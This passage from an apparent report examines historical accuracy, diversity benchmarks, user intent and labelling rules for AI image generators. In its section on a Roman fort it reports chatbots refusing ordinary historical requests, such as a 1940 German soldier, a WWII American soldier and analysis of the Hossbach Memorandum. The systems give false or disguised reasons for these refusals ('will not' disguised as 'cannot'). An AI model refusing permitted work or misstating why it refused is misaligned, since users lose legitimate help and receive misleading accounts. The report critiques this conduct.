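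*ToolArtist* (2026) describes a system that can use tools before it draws, a later approach related to fact-augmented prompts. One test asked for a working woman walking home through Whitechapel, in the East End of London, in November 1889. The checklist had ten points, including cobblestones, gas lamps, coal smoke and a patched dress. The system met six points, and its two rivals met three each. Every point is plausible, but together they describe Whitechapel as it appears in films about Jack the Ripper. None concerns the Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe who made up a large part of the district's population by then.

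*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing who should appear in an image. Its benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts, such as "farmer", for which a system should show varied people, and 40 for which the right gender or race is fixed. It penalises systems for showing too little variety in the first group and for adding people who don't belong in the second. Nearly all the models tested, including Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3, rarely added people who didn't belong, but most showed too little variety where it was appropriate. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety but added people who didn't belong more often.

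DivBench assigns a fixed race to "samurai" and "Roman legionary". By that standard, a picture of Yasuke, the African retainer of a Japanese warlord, is an error, and so is one of an African legionary like Saturninus, whose tombstone stood on Hadrian's Wall. The method that scored best excludes such rare people by design, because it asks a language model several times which gender and race suit each prompt and writes the majority answer into the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are simplified and offer them only as a tool for detecting bias.

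More recent audits have mostly looked at the present. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examined 3,200 images from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 and found that neutral prompts did not produce a neutral mix of people. There seem to be no published results from DoFaiR or HistVis for the leading image systems of 2026, so it is unclear from these benchmarks whether those systems still make the mistakes Gemini made in 2024.

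### Three ways to fill a set of four pictures

Chatbots have often offered several pictures for one request. Suppose a user asks for a picture of one person in a historical role and gets four, and that one in 50 people who held the role belonged to some minority. The software could always show the most common type of person, choose each person at random in proportion to the real shares, or include one member of the minority in every set.

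If the four are chosen at random, the chance that none belongs to the minority is 0.98⁴, or 92.2 percent, so about 7.8 percent of sets include at least one member of the minority. The last two columns give these sets' scores under the DoFaiR and HistVis methods, assuming that only two of the seven groups ever held the role.

| Method | Sets that include the minority | Minority's share of the people shown | Involved-group accuracy, as in DoFaiR | Gap from the real share, as in HistVis |
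|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common type | 0% | 0% | 86% | 2 points too low |
| In proportion | 7.8% | 2% on average | 87% | None on average |
| Always one member | 100% | 25% | 100% | 23 points too high |

Different methods score best on the two benchmarks. DoFaiR's score is highest for sets that always include a member of the minority, although these show the minority at more than twelve times its real share. HistVis's score is best for the proportional sets, but it is almost as good for sets that never show the minority. A developer could therefore score well on either benchmark while misrepresenting how common the minority was.

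No single set of four can match a 2 percent share, because the only possible shares are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. Choosing people in proportion is accurate only across many sets, and about 92 users in 100 would still see nobody from the minority. Including the minority conflicts with keeping it in proportion because so few people are shown. A single picture of a crowd of 50 can do both by including one member of the minority.

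Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that accuracy and diversity must conflict, but the proof depends on how they defined the two. An answer is accurate if it names the group that ranks highest or lowest on some statistic, such as income in the United States today. Diversity is how evenly the answers are spread over the groups, from 0 to 1. If there are *k* groups and the accuracy is *a*, then

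diversity ≤ −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

When *a* is 1, every answer names the top group and diversity is 0. If the role in the example is scored this way, with two groups and the more common one as the right answer, sets that never show the minority are perfectly accurate. Sets that match the historical proportions score 0.98 for accuracy and only 0.14 for diversity, so they don't get the highest score on either measure. If accuracy meant matching the real shares, these proportional sets would be perfectly accurate, and some of them would still show the minority.

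Someone therefore has to choose a target before measuring anything. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, some audits of present-day images use equal numbers from each group as the target, and others use real proportions. Software can aim at either. In the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user sets the shares and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group.

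Checking whether a system samples in proportion takes more pictures than these benchmarks use. HistVis has ten per prompt from each model. If the true share of a minority is one in 50, a proportional system would show nobody from that minority in 82 percent of such batches, and those batches would look the same as ones from a system that never shows them. With DivBench's 100 pictures per prompt, this would still happen 13 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one member, a tester needs 149 pictures and a way of classifying faces that errs much less often than one time in 50. The tester also needs a reliable figure for the historical share.

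## What people want when they ask for history

A tester who counts faces against a target share may not be measuring what the person who made the request wanted. People who ask for a picture or story of the past generally have one of three aims. Some want typicality. A child who needs a Viking farm for a school project, for example, wants to see what one usually looked like. Others want possibility. A novelist may have a particular scene in mind and need it to be one that could have happened. The third aim is reinterpretation, in which the past is changed on purpose, as in *Hamilton*.

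Whether a picture is right can depend on what the user wants it for. A picture of a farm run by a woman with a sword and two shields would mislead the child but might delight the novelist. If a user asks for Washington in the style of a *Hamilton* poster, it would be a mistake to give them an accurate white Washington.

Tim Cole, a historian of the Holocaust, told The Independent that for him, accuracy in historical drama is largely about the "truth claims" a work makes. His example was *Schindler's List*, which American schools received free. Few people say what they will do with the picture they request, so a model usually has to infer their aim from the wording.

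Little is known about what people request. Frédéric Clavert, a historian at the University of Luxembourg, is looking for references to the past in some 10 million prompts written for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Popular themes include the World Wars, Napoleon and the legends of King Arthur, according to C²DH's *How AI sees the past* (2026), an article from his research centre. In an earlier pilot study, *prompting the past* (Clavert, 2024), he collected 1,908 prompts by searching a public gallery for "european union". Many mixed current politicians with medieval heraldry or Soviet poster art. He illustrated the study with a picture from the gallery, "a portrait of Mr Bean as Napoléon Bonaparte". Reinterpretation therefore seems to be a common aim, but nobody has counted how common. The prompts don't show who wrote them or why, so Clavert would like to interview users.

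### How wording signals the aim

Hardly anyone who asks for "a Viking" expects to see the armed woman from grave Bj 581 at Birka, although she would literally satisfy the request. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch helped to explain why. For "Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories" (1975), she had students rate how good an example of its category each thing was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). As birds, robins scored 1.02 and penguins 4.53. In other experiments, people were faster to confirm that something belonged to a category when it was a typical member than when it was an atypical one. Rosch called the clearest examples of a category its prototypes.

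A prototype needn't be a common member of its category. Chickens far outnumber robins, but the students rated them only slightly better than penguins as examples of birds. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the best examples share many features with other members of the category and few with members of neighbouring categories. The popular image of a Viking fits this pattern well. Most people in Viking-Age Scandinavia farmed, but a Norse farmer looked much like a farmer elsewhere in northern Europe, whereas a man with an axe on a longship is distinctive.

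A prototype can even include something false. Archaeologists have never found a horned battle helmet from the Viking Age, and the popular image of one owes much to the costumes for Wagner's operas in 1876. So a user who expects "a typical Viking" may be expecting a familiar one, which is not what this report's first grade means. An image with horns would meet that expectation but be historically inaccurate.

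"Vikings" raises a further problem, because a plural without an article can refer to a whole kind. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie studied sentences about kinds, called generics, in "Generics: Cognition and Acquisition" (2008). People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do. They reject "ducks are female", although about half are, including all those that lay eggs. They also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than one in a hundred do. No fixed percentage can explain all three judgements.

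Leslie argues that people generalise easily from features that answer a basic question about a kind, such as how it reproduces, and from striking features, often dangerous ones, that people would want a warning about. "Vikings raided monasteries" sounds true for the second reason, even if most Scandinavians of the time never raided one. Other researchers disagree with parts of this theory. Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman, for example, explain the same judgements by listeners' expectations about how common a feature is in other kinds. But they too reject the idea that a fixed percentage of a kind must have a feature for the generalisation to be true.

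A picture of five raiders on a beach therefore fairly illustrates a sentence people accept, though it represents the population poorly. Asking for "Vikings" gives an artist more room than asking for "a Viking", because a picture of several people can include a raider along with the women, children and slaves who lived in the same settlement.

Rosch's and Leslie's work explains what comes to mind, but not why a speaker can rely on it. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed in *Presumptive Meanings* (2000) that listeners take a simple description to mean the stereotypical case, and an unusual description to mean an unusual one. Someone who asked for a bird but wanted a penguin would have said so. By this reasoning, a short prompt is some evidence that the user wants the standard example, and an added adjective is much stronger evidence that the user wants something else.

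The adjective in "a Black Viking trader" probably means that the user has noticed the default Viking is white and wants a different one. Such a man is possible, though there seems to be no record of a Black man trading as a Viking. The *Fragmentary Annals of Ireland* describe Vikings bringing North African captives, called "blue men" in the text, to Ireland in the ninth century. The word "trader" suggests that the user wants someone who could have existed, since trade is a believable reason for him to be there. A model should draw him and make sure that his scales, clothes and boat belong to the period. The user hasn't asked whether Viking traders were often Black, which is a separate question.

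"The signing of the Declaration" refers to one event with a known list of people, so there is no need for a standard example. The familiar picture can still mislead. Many Americans imagine the scene from John Trumbull's painting in the US Capitol, which shows 42 of the 56 signers and depicts the presentation of a draft in June 1776. Most delegates signed on 2 August. Anyone who writes "the Declaration" also assumes it is clear which one they mean, though over a hundred countries have one.

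A user who asks for "the Founding Fathers reimagined" allows a departure from the historical record but doesn't say what kind. They may want a cast like *Hamilton*'s, or the same white men as astronauts. A user who asks for "Mr Bean as Napoléon" also allows a departure, and the word "as" makes the request clearer by specifying the change. Without a word like "reimagined" or "as", a user who asks for the Founding Fathers hasn't given permission to change who they were.

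### What users accept and prefer

The most relevant experiment is small. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, had 29 students at the University of Washington each make a collage of ten pictures on a subject of their choice. Nine chose history, with subjects such as a Roman gladiator, the French Revolution and the signing of the Declaration of Independence. All of them began with a plain image generator and then tried to improve the collage with three other tools, in varying order:

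- One silently rewrote the prompt using the diversity instruction that users had extracted from DALL·E 3.
- One suggested more detailed wordings, and the student chose among them.
- One searched Wikipedia for heavily disputed pages related to the subject. It offered interpretations that challenged common assumptions, each with an explanation and a source.

The students explained aloud why they added each picture, and the researchers sorted the reasons. A picture could have several reasons. The students also rated each tool from 1 to 5.

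| Tool | Added for diversity | Added for familiarity | Added for realism | Appropriate | Control | Changed my mental picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 26% | 44% | 40% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Silent diversity rewriting | 24% | 47% | 42% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Suggested wordings | 38% | 53% | 24% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Disputed interpretations | 45% | 42% | 39% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

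Silent rewriting produced more varied people, but that variety did not make students more likely to choose its pictures. Students also felt less in control. One said its images of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period". Another objected that racially mixed groups of Second World War soldiers could give people a false idea of race relations at the time.

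One student hesitated to include non-white women in a collage about women's suffrage because many American leaders of the movement held racist views. The student added them after reading the disputed-interpretations tool's explanation that Black women had led suffrage organisations of their own. Like the men of the Indian Legion, these women are easier to depict accurately in their own organisations than scattered through other people's.

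De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite this experiment as a sign that users are more receptive to diversity when a system is open about it and gives it an authentic context. The students' comments support that, but the scores can't isolate the cause. The disputed-interpretations tool offered a choice, an explanation and a source. The suggested-wordings tool offered only the choice and got about the same ratings for appropriateness and control, so the choice may have been enough to produce those ratings. The explanations and sources may account for the larger change in students' mental pictures with the disputed-interpretations tool, although the researchers had also designed it to challenge assumptions. Variety is also more useful in a collage meant to show every relevant aspect of a subject than in a single illustration.

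Users can also accept or reject an image for reasons other than its accuracy. For the student who chose the signing of the Declaration, the tool drew on Haiti's declaration of independence, among others, and produced non-white signers. The student was pleased and admitted to having been "so narrow-minded", but a teacher preparing a lesson on the signing in Philadelphia would have needed a different image. Another student accepted that Sudanese Arabs exist but rejected a picture of one because it didn't "resonate".

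People are also drawn to the familiar in images of present-day subjects. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in the United States and showed them pairs of image sets for prompts such as "a manager". One set came from the plain prompt and the other from a prompt rewritten to reduce stereotypes. In 153 comparisons, people preferred the rewritten version 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. When participants described what they expected to see, they talked about clothes, props and backgrounds and rarely mentioned sex or ethnicity. Users who ask for a Roman soldier may likewise think mainly about his armour until they see a face they didn't expect.

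Some people want something other than the usual version. *I Recall the Past* (2025) describes people using AI to make images about heritage sites they knew, and lists reinterpretation as one of three ways the software helped them. A generated picture of a sculpture brought back one participant's childhood fear of it. A photograph would have recorded the sculpture more accurately, but it might not have shown what frightened her.

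Users' preferences about diversity also varied considerably in *POET* (2025), a study of a tool that widens the range of generated images. Some participants wrote stereotypes into their prompts to please a wider audience. A YouGov poll, *Race and Film/TV Casting* (2026), surveyed 1,114 US adult citizens during the argument over Nolan's *Odyssey*. When asked what mattered most in how much they liked a film, 67 percent chose the story and only 3 percent the visuals. That might reassure a director, but it is less relevant to image requests, where the user receives only a picture.

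The people shown in an image may also care how they are portrayed. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) trained models on how three disability communities wanted to appear. The models' scores matched the communities' ratings better than widely used image metrics did. Researchers can't collect such ratings from people in a Roman garrison, and any descendants may disagree.

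All this is weak evidence of what people want when they ask for history. The nine historical collages came from students at one American university, and their subjects included Jesus and Krishna. There seems to be no large study of whether people prefer typical or rare figures in pictures of the past, and even less is known about what they want from stories.

### One Roman fort, five responses

Suppose a primary-school teacher types "a Roman fort in Britain" shortly before a lesson. The teacher probably wants a typical one. A chatbot can draw its default image, draw a set of varied scenes, ask a question, add a sentence of context, or refuse.

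The default response is likely to show rows of legionaries in strip armour with curved rectangular shields. This is the prototype of a Roman soldier, but it is wrong for most forts in northern Britain, where the garrisons were mainly auxiliaries, soldiers recruited in the provinces who usually wore mail and carried flat shields. A better default would show a particular fort at a particular date. Vindolanda, just south of where Hadrian's Wall would later stand, was a timber fort in about AD 100. Its commander's wife, Sulpicia Lepidina, received an invitation to a birthday party there. Archaeologists have also dug up women's and children's shoes at the fort, so a picture that included women and children would be more typical than one without them.

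A chatbot that varies the scene across a set of pictures has to choose what to vary. Silent diversity rewriting varies the faces, and could put men from every province in one barracks. The chatbot could vary the fort instead. One picture could show Vindolanda, another the Syrian archers at Carvoran in the 130s, and another Aballava in the 250s, when the unit of Moors was there. Each picture would be internally consistent, though so small a set can't show how common each kind of garrison was. The teacher might also want to control the variety directly, which is the idea behind *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), a project that began with interviews of only eight people.

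Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, surveyed 143 people who made AI images at least once a month. Sixty percent had found a model's incorrect assumptions frustrating, and 91 percent thought it could help if the model asked clarifying questions first, though a third of that group chose the weakest positive answer.

The researchers also built three systems that ask questions. A simulated user with a target picture in mind answered them, and human raters then ranked the results against pictures made without questions. For content, one of the three questioning systems came first in 79 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the set of images, which is only somewhat above the 75 percent expected if all four methods were equally good. The systems did better on style. But they had up to fifteen rounds of questions, and few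 teachers would answer that many.

The choice of question matters more than the number. One of the systems ranks each unsettled detail by

importance × entropy, where entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the system gives to each option, so entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely. If the fort is equally likely to be timber or stone, the entropy is 1. If the system puts the chance of a North African garrison at 2 percent, the entropy is only 0.14. The system would ask about the garrison first only if it rated the garrison seven times as important as the walls. A system that asks only about what it finds uncertain will seldom ask about rare people, because it gives their presence a very low probability.

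The question "Which fort is your class studying?" avoids this difficulty. It is easy to answer, and the reply settles the details of the walls, armour and garrison. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes the effort of answering into account. It compares limits on the number of questions and describes a design tool that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions depending on how the user responds.

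A sentence of context takes less of the teacher's time. The chatbot could draw Vindolanda and add that its soldiers came mostly from what are now Belgium and the Netherlands, while other forts had units from Syria and North Africa. The class would then learn about the rarer garrisons without seeing them at the wrong fort. The students in Seattle liked having text beside the pictures, and several said it helped them interpret them. But the sentence has to be true, and like a caption, it helps only people who see it with the picture. For this teacher, the best response is probably the dated picture with that sentence, followed by an offer to draw a different fort. The offer gives the teacher most of the choice that a question would, without delaying the lesson.

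Refusal has drawbacks that a company may not notice, even though it looks like the cautious choice. Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, tested ChatGPT in April 2026. It refused to draw a German soldier of 1940 but drew one of 1941. When she asked why, it replied that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. Waddington points out in *The Presence of Absence* (2026) that 1941 was the year of Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union. German units murdered hundreds of thousands of Jews behind the front by the end of that year. Besides not getting the picture, a student who believed the chatbot would have come away with a false idea about the war.

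Two requests aren't enough to identify the rule behind the refusal, and there may not have been one, since the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Waddington warns that the system's account of itself is "no more reliable than anything else it produces". Refusals aren't limited to pictures of perpetrators. In a test by GZERO's *AI doesn't understand race or history*, DALL-E would not draw an American soldier of the Second World War. These refusals matter because the World Wars are among the parts of the past that people request most.

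Some requests deserve a refusal, such as one for a neo-Nazi recruiting poster, but the system should still give the real reason. When Waddington asked one platform to analyse the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of Hitler's war plans that undergraduates have studied for decades, it replied that it lacked the capacity to help. She calls this "will not" disguised as "cannot". That answer leaves a user unsure whether to reword the request, appeal or give up. A teacher who got the same answer when asking for a picture of a Roman fort would probably take the first one from an image search, which may well show the legionaries in strip armour.

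## Separating evidence from invention

Even a picture with the right fort, armour and garrison includes many details that nobody knows. A written description can call a cloak "woollen" without giving its colour, but a colour picture has to show it in red, brown or some other colour.

The archaeologist Stephan Blum and the art historian Michael La Corte based an argument on this difference in The Conversation in November 2026. Their article, *AI won't ever make a historically accurate film*, responded to Grok's *Odyssey*, the AI series that Elon Musk had promised would be historically accurate. They argued that the promise had failed before the software made the first frame. According to Arkeofili's *Yapay Zeka, Tarihsel Olarak Doğru Bir Film Yapabilir mi?* (2026), they did not try to judge the film's quality or list its mistakes.

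Only a small part of the past survives in the ground, and archaeologists have dug up only part of that. The storerooms of the Troy excavations hold spindle whorls and loom weights, the tools of spinners and weavers, but none of the cloth. Blum and La Corte imagine giving Grok everything the Troy project has, including a century and a half of plans, pottery drawings and photographs. Grok would still have no cloak to copy, and because it has to fill every pixel, it would base one on films, games and paintings. The result would look convincing even though researchers know only the fibre, not the colour.

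Múlt-kor's *A mesterséges intelligencia sosem fog pontos történelmi filmet készíteni* (2026) summarises a proposal for pictures that separate what is documented from what is assumed. Under this proposal, if only a few metal fragments of a suit of armour survive, the software would show several possible suits side by side.

The argument is less specific to AI than the article's title suggests. Christopher Nolan's costume designers also had to choose colours, as does anyone who paints a scene for a museum. But a painter can explain the choice, whereas nobody can find out why a generator made the cloak red. A user can reduce the amount of invented detail by asking the generator for an ink drawing, which leaves the cloak uncoloured, although the cloak will still have a particular length and some way of fastening.

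New methods can also fill a gap with evidence. *Colorful ancient Roman altars recreated using X-ray scans* (Paul, 2026) reports that the National Museum of Scotland is showing Roman altars in their original colours, which researchers worked out from X-ray scans. Scanning needs surviving traces, such as paint on stone, so it usually can't help with a cloak that has rotted away.

Blum and La Corte are right that a complete scene is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a picture contains ten independent guesses, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Showing alternatives solves only part of the problem. Three options for each of the ten details would make 59,049 pictures, so somebody still has to decide which differences a viewer most needs to see.

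Filling gaps from older pictures also repeats their artists' omissions. Colleen Morgan, an archaeologist at the University of York, gives two examples in SAPIENS's *The Hopes and Hazards for AI in Reconstructing Ancient Worlds*. Stephanie Moser examined 550 reconstructions of early humans and found that only men were shown hunting, making tools or performing rituals. Diane Gifford-Gonzalez studied 231 pictures of prehistoric men and found none in which a man touched a child or a woman. Generators now learn from such images, which Morgan calls "sticky" because people keep using them after the evidence has changed.

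### What the London Charter and the Seville Principles require

Archaeologists faced this problem with computer models long before generative AI. The Irish Times' *Picture this* quotes the question that led to the London Charter: "How do you footnote a visual argument?" Work on the charter began in 2006, and the current version dates from 2009.

*A New Introduction to the London Charter* (Denard, 2012) explains why pictures need special rules. A scholarly article lays out its argument and cites its sources, but a finished picture shows only the conclusion, so viewers can't tell whether it is based on research or guesswork. Photorealism makes this worse because it makes a picture look accurate when it may not be.

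The charter places several duties on people who make such pictures:

- They should identify their sources and evaluate them in a structured way, according to the London Charter's *The Principles*.
- They should tell users whether a picture shows a thing as it now exists, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction. The London Charter's *Principle 4* adds that they should make clear "the extent and nature of any factual uncertainty".
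- They should publish the decisions they made along the way, so that others can see how they got from the sources to the picture. Specialists call this record paradata.

None of this bans photorealism. Denard stresses that the London Charter leaves the choice of method to the makers, who should choose whatever suits their aim. Its *Preamble* includes entertainment that reconstructs the past but excludes contemporary art. A film advertised as historically accurate is therefore covered, while a poster of Washington in the style of *Hamilton* probably isn't.

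The Seville Principles of 2011 adapt the charter to archaeology. López Menchero and Grande (2018), in *The principles of the Seville Charter*, say the aim is to make the charter easier to apply in that field. The principles require that people can always distinguish what is authentic from what is not. They also call for alternative reconstructions, but only if these are equally well supported. This usefully limits Blum and La Corte's proposal, because a weak theory shown beside a strong one in the same style would look just as convincing.

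Both documents depend on people choosing to follow them. ICOMOS, the international council for monuments and sites, ratified the Seville Principles in 2017, but *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (2025) was still proposing a committee to oversee their use.

A generated picture can hardly meet the requirement for paradata. The user can save the prompt, the name of the model and the date, but these don't explain why, for example, a cloak is red. The user can partly solve this by making the important choices before generating anything. A user who decides on undyed wool, notes the reason and puts "undyed wool" in the prompt has a record of that choice, though the software will still choose everything the prompt doesn't mention.

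In SAPIENS, Morgan recounts the illustrator Simon James's observation that some artists hide what they don't know behind clouds of smoke. The smoke lets them avoid inventing a building, but viewers see a fire rather than a gap in the evidence. Dashed outlines, pale colours or plain grey shapes make the gap easier to notice.

### Rating the parts of a scene

A more exact method is to give each part of a picture a score. In 2017, Pablo Aparicio Resco and César Figueiredo published a ten-level scale for this, adapted from a project on medieval Constantinople. Level 1 is imagination and level 2 is a guess based on similar structures. Levels 3 and 4 are for written sources, 5 and 6 for old pictures, and 7 and 8 for archaeological remains or comparable records. Things that still exist get a 9 if they have changed and a 10 if they haven't. Each level has a colour, so an artist can publish a second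 version of the picture that shows how well supported each part is.

Suppose a picture shows a woman weaving in a house in Late Bronze Age Troy. Its parts might score as follows:

| Part of the scene | Basis | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Loom weights | The originals survive | 10 |
| City wall seen through the door | Parts of it still stand | 9 |
| Stone base of the house | Excavated remains | 8 |
| Wool as the fibre | Spinning tools and sheep bones | 7 |
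| Wooden frame of the loom | Looms on much later Greek vases | 2 |
| Purple border on this cloth | A guess from other evidence of dyeing | 2 |
| The weaver's face and skin colour | Nothing | 1 |

Excavators at Troy have found heaps of crushed murex shells, the waste from making purple dye. The shells are good evidence that some Trojans dyed cloth purple, but they don't show that this woman did. As with Bertrande de Rols, research into a person's surroundings narrows the choices but doesn't settle what was true of that person.

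The levels rank kinds of evidence, not how likely a detail is to be right. The loom's frame scores only 2, although it probably existed, because the threads and weights had to hang from something. Homer's description of a hero in solid gold armour is almost certainly wrong, but it scores 4 because it is a detailed text.

The levels also don't measure how common something was. John Blanke, the Black trumpeter at Henry VIII's court, appears in a painted roll, so a portrait of him could score 5 or 6. If no picture of a particular white trumpeter survives, his face scores 1, even though most of the king's trumpeters were white. Viewers need to know both how strong the evidence is and how common the thing was, because labeling Blanke only "well supported" could make him look typical, and labeling him only "rare" could make him look doubtful.

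Combining the scores for a whole scene is harder. Multiplying probabilities lowers the score with every added detail, as the ten guesses showed. Franco Niccolucci, a joint chair of the London Charter, and Sorin Hermon proposed using fuzzy logic instead, which makes a scene as reliable as its least reliable part. Ten guesses of 0.7 would still score 0.7. But a single invented face would reduce a carefully researched street's score to that of the face, so a coloured map of the picture is more informative than any one number.

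### Invented lives and invented scenes

These methods help people who want to be accurate. Others use generators to make up the past for attention or money.

Popular TikTok videos show the past through the eyes of someone who has just woken up there, for example in a town during the Black Death. When the BBC showed such videos to historians in early 2025, Amy Boyington pointed out large glass windows and what looked like a railway track in a scene set in the 1300s. The creators said they wanted to interest people in history, and some viewers probably did read more. But while a railway track is an easy mistake to spot, few viewers would notice that a crowd had the wrong hats, or that the video had left out half of the town's inhabitants.

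Some fabrications put a real person into a false scene. In October 2025, users of OpenAI's video app Sora made clips of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. OpenAI stopped the app from generating videos of him after his estate complained. Few people would have mistaken that clip for real footage, but a less absurd change to his words would be harder to detect.

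Fabricated Black history is older than AI. For decades people have passed around a speech on how to control enslaved people by setting them against each other, supposedly given in Virginia in 1712 by a slave owner called Willie Lynch. Historians consider it a modern hoax, partly because it contains words such as "refueling". A forger with a current language model would probably avoid that mistake, since GPT-6 Astra can match the language of a given decade almost perfectly.

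Fake pictures of the Holocaust have drawn the strongest protests. One Facebook post showed a curly-haired girl on a tricycle and said she was Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who had died at Auschwitz. The news agency AFP reported that there was no evidence she had existed. The Auschwitz Memorial complained in 2025 that pages were also copying its short biographies of real victims and adding generated faces. That August, the BBC traced many such images to people, some of them in Pakistan, whom Facebook paid for popular posts.

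If a photograph of a real victim exists, a false portrait can't be excused as filling a gap. If none exists, the generated face hides the fact that the murderers often destroyed a family's pictures along with the family.

In January 2026, German memorial sites and documentation centres, including those at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau, wrote an open letter to social media companies. The memorials described invented scenes of children behind barbed wire and of prisoners meeting their liberators. They asked the companies to act without waiting for complaints and to stop paying the accounts responsible. They also warned that the many fakes were making people distrust authentic documents.

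### Do fakes make real cases easier to dismiss?

The memorials' warning applies to any rare case whose evidence most people can't examine. Suppose the internet contains 90 genuine posts about little-known Black people in European history and 10 invented ones. A reader who can't tell them apart should give each post a 90 percent chance of being genuine. If generators raise the number of invented posts to 810, that chance falls to 10 percent for every post, including a genuine one about John Blanke.

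Fakes do far more damage to belief in rare cases than in typical ones, because the evidence for a rare case is often a single wage book, grave or photograph. Belief that there were white trumpeters at the Tudor court doesn't depend on any one picture, so a thousand fake portraits of them would change little.

References can restore much of the lost trust. Suppose that 90 percent of the genuine posts link to a document that supports them, and only 1 percent of the invented ones do. Then 81 of the posts with such a link are genuine and about 8 are invented. A reader who checks the link can again be about 91 percent confident that the post is genuine. The reader has to check it because language models can also make up references.

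Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when the public knows fakes exist. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing generated video became cheap to make, so video may offer less protection now.

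In another experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. Both experiments concerned living politicians. No experiment seems to have tested whether invented historical figures make people doubt real ones.

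People also rejected rare cases long before they could blame AI, as the commentator did when he mocked the BBC's dark-skinned Roman officer in 2017. Fakes may give people like him a better excuse without changing what they believe. Fakes may do more harm to people with no firm opinion, who would have accepted the evidence if they had trusted it.

### How pictures change beliefs and memories

There is better evidence that false pictures change what people believe about events. In a 2007 study by Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus, 299 people in Italy answered questions about two protests after seeing real or altered photographs. One altered photograph added crowds beside the man who stood in front of the tanks in Beijing in 1989. Participants who saw it gave higher estimates of how many people were there. The other added riot police and a masked demonstrator to a peaceful march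 in Rome in 2003, and participants who saw it remembered more violence.

AI can have a similar effect on memories of recently seen pictures. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a set of photographs and later showed some of these people altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those false memories.

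Text alone may be enough to create false memories, however. Gillian Murphy and colleagues told 436 people about film remakes that didn't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith. On average, 49 percent said they remembered a fake remake, and written descriptions misled people about as often as deepfake clips. A chatbot's invented story about the past could therefore be as harmful as an invented picture.

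People today know the court of Henry VIII only secondhand, so the most relevant research is about how people learn history. In an experiment that Andrew Butler and colleagues published in 2009, students read accurate texts about historical events and watched clips from feature films about them. When a clip agreed with the text, the students remembered more of the text. When it contradicted the text, they gave the film's version as the answer about half the time, even though they had read the correct one. A general warning that films can be inaccurate did little to prevent this, but a specific warning about what the film got wrong was much more effective.

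This result is a reason not to rely on a general label such as "AI-generated". It would be better to tell viewers that the weaver's loom weights are real and the colour of her cloth is a guess.

### Labelling rules and what labels can do

European law requires the general kind of label. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. Companies that provide generators must also mark their output in a form software can read, but a later amendment gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for generators already on the market.

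The law lightens the disclosure duty for art but doesn't remove it, although people often say that art is exempt. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the makers still have to disclose that the work contains generated material, in a way that doesn't spoil it. A line in the credits could be enough. Grok's *Odyssey* would probably qualify as fiction, even though Musk promised historical accuracy. Its makers already advertise that they used AI.

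The law covers only some invented history. It defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fake photograph of the gate at Auschwitz seems to meet this definition, but a portrait of an invented girl in an unidentified village may not. Private users don't have to label what they make for personal purposes. Text needs a label only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, and even then it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A historical short story would therefore seldom need a label.

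Labels can also disappear before anyone sees them. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social media platforms. The file contained a standard digital record of its origin, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. A label printed inside the picture is harder to lose, but anyone can crop it out.

Even labels that people see have mixed effects. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people were less likely to believe headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false. A careful reconstruction of Troy would get the same label as the girl on the tricycle, and might lose as much trust. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues also found that when only some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe the false headlines that had none.

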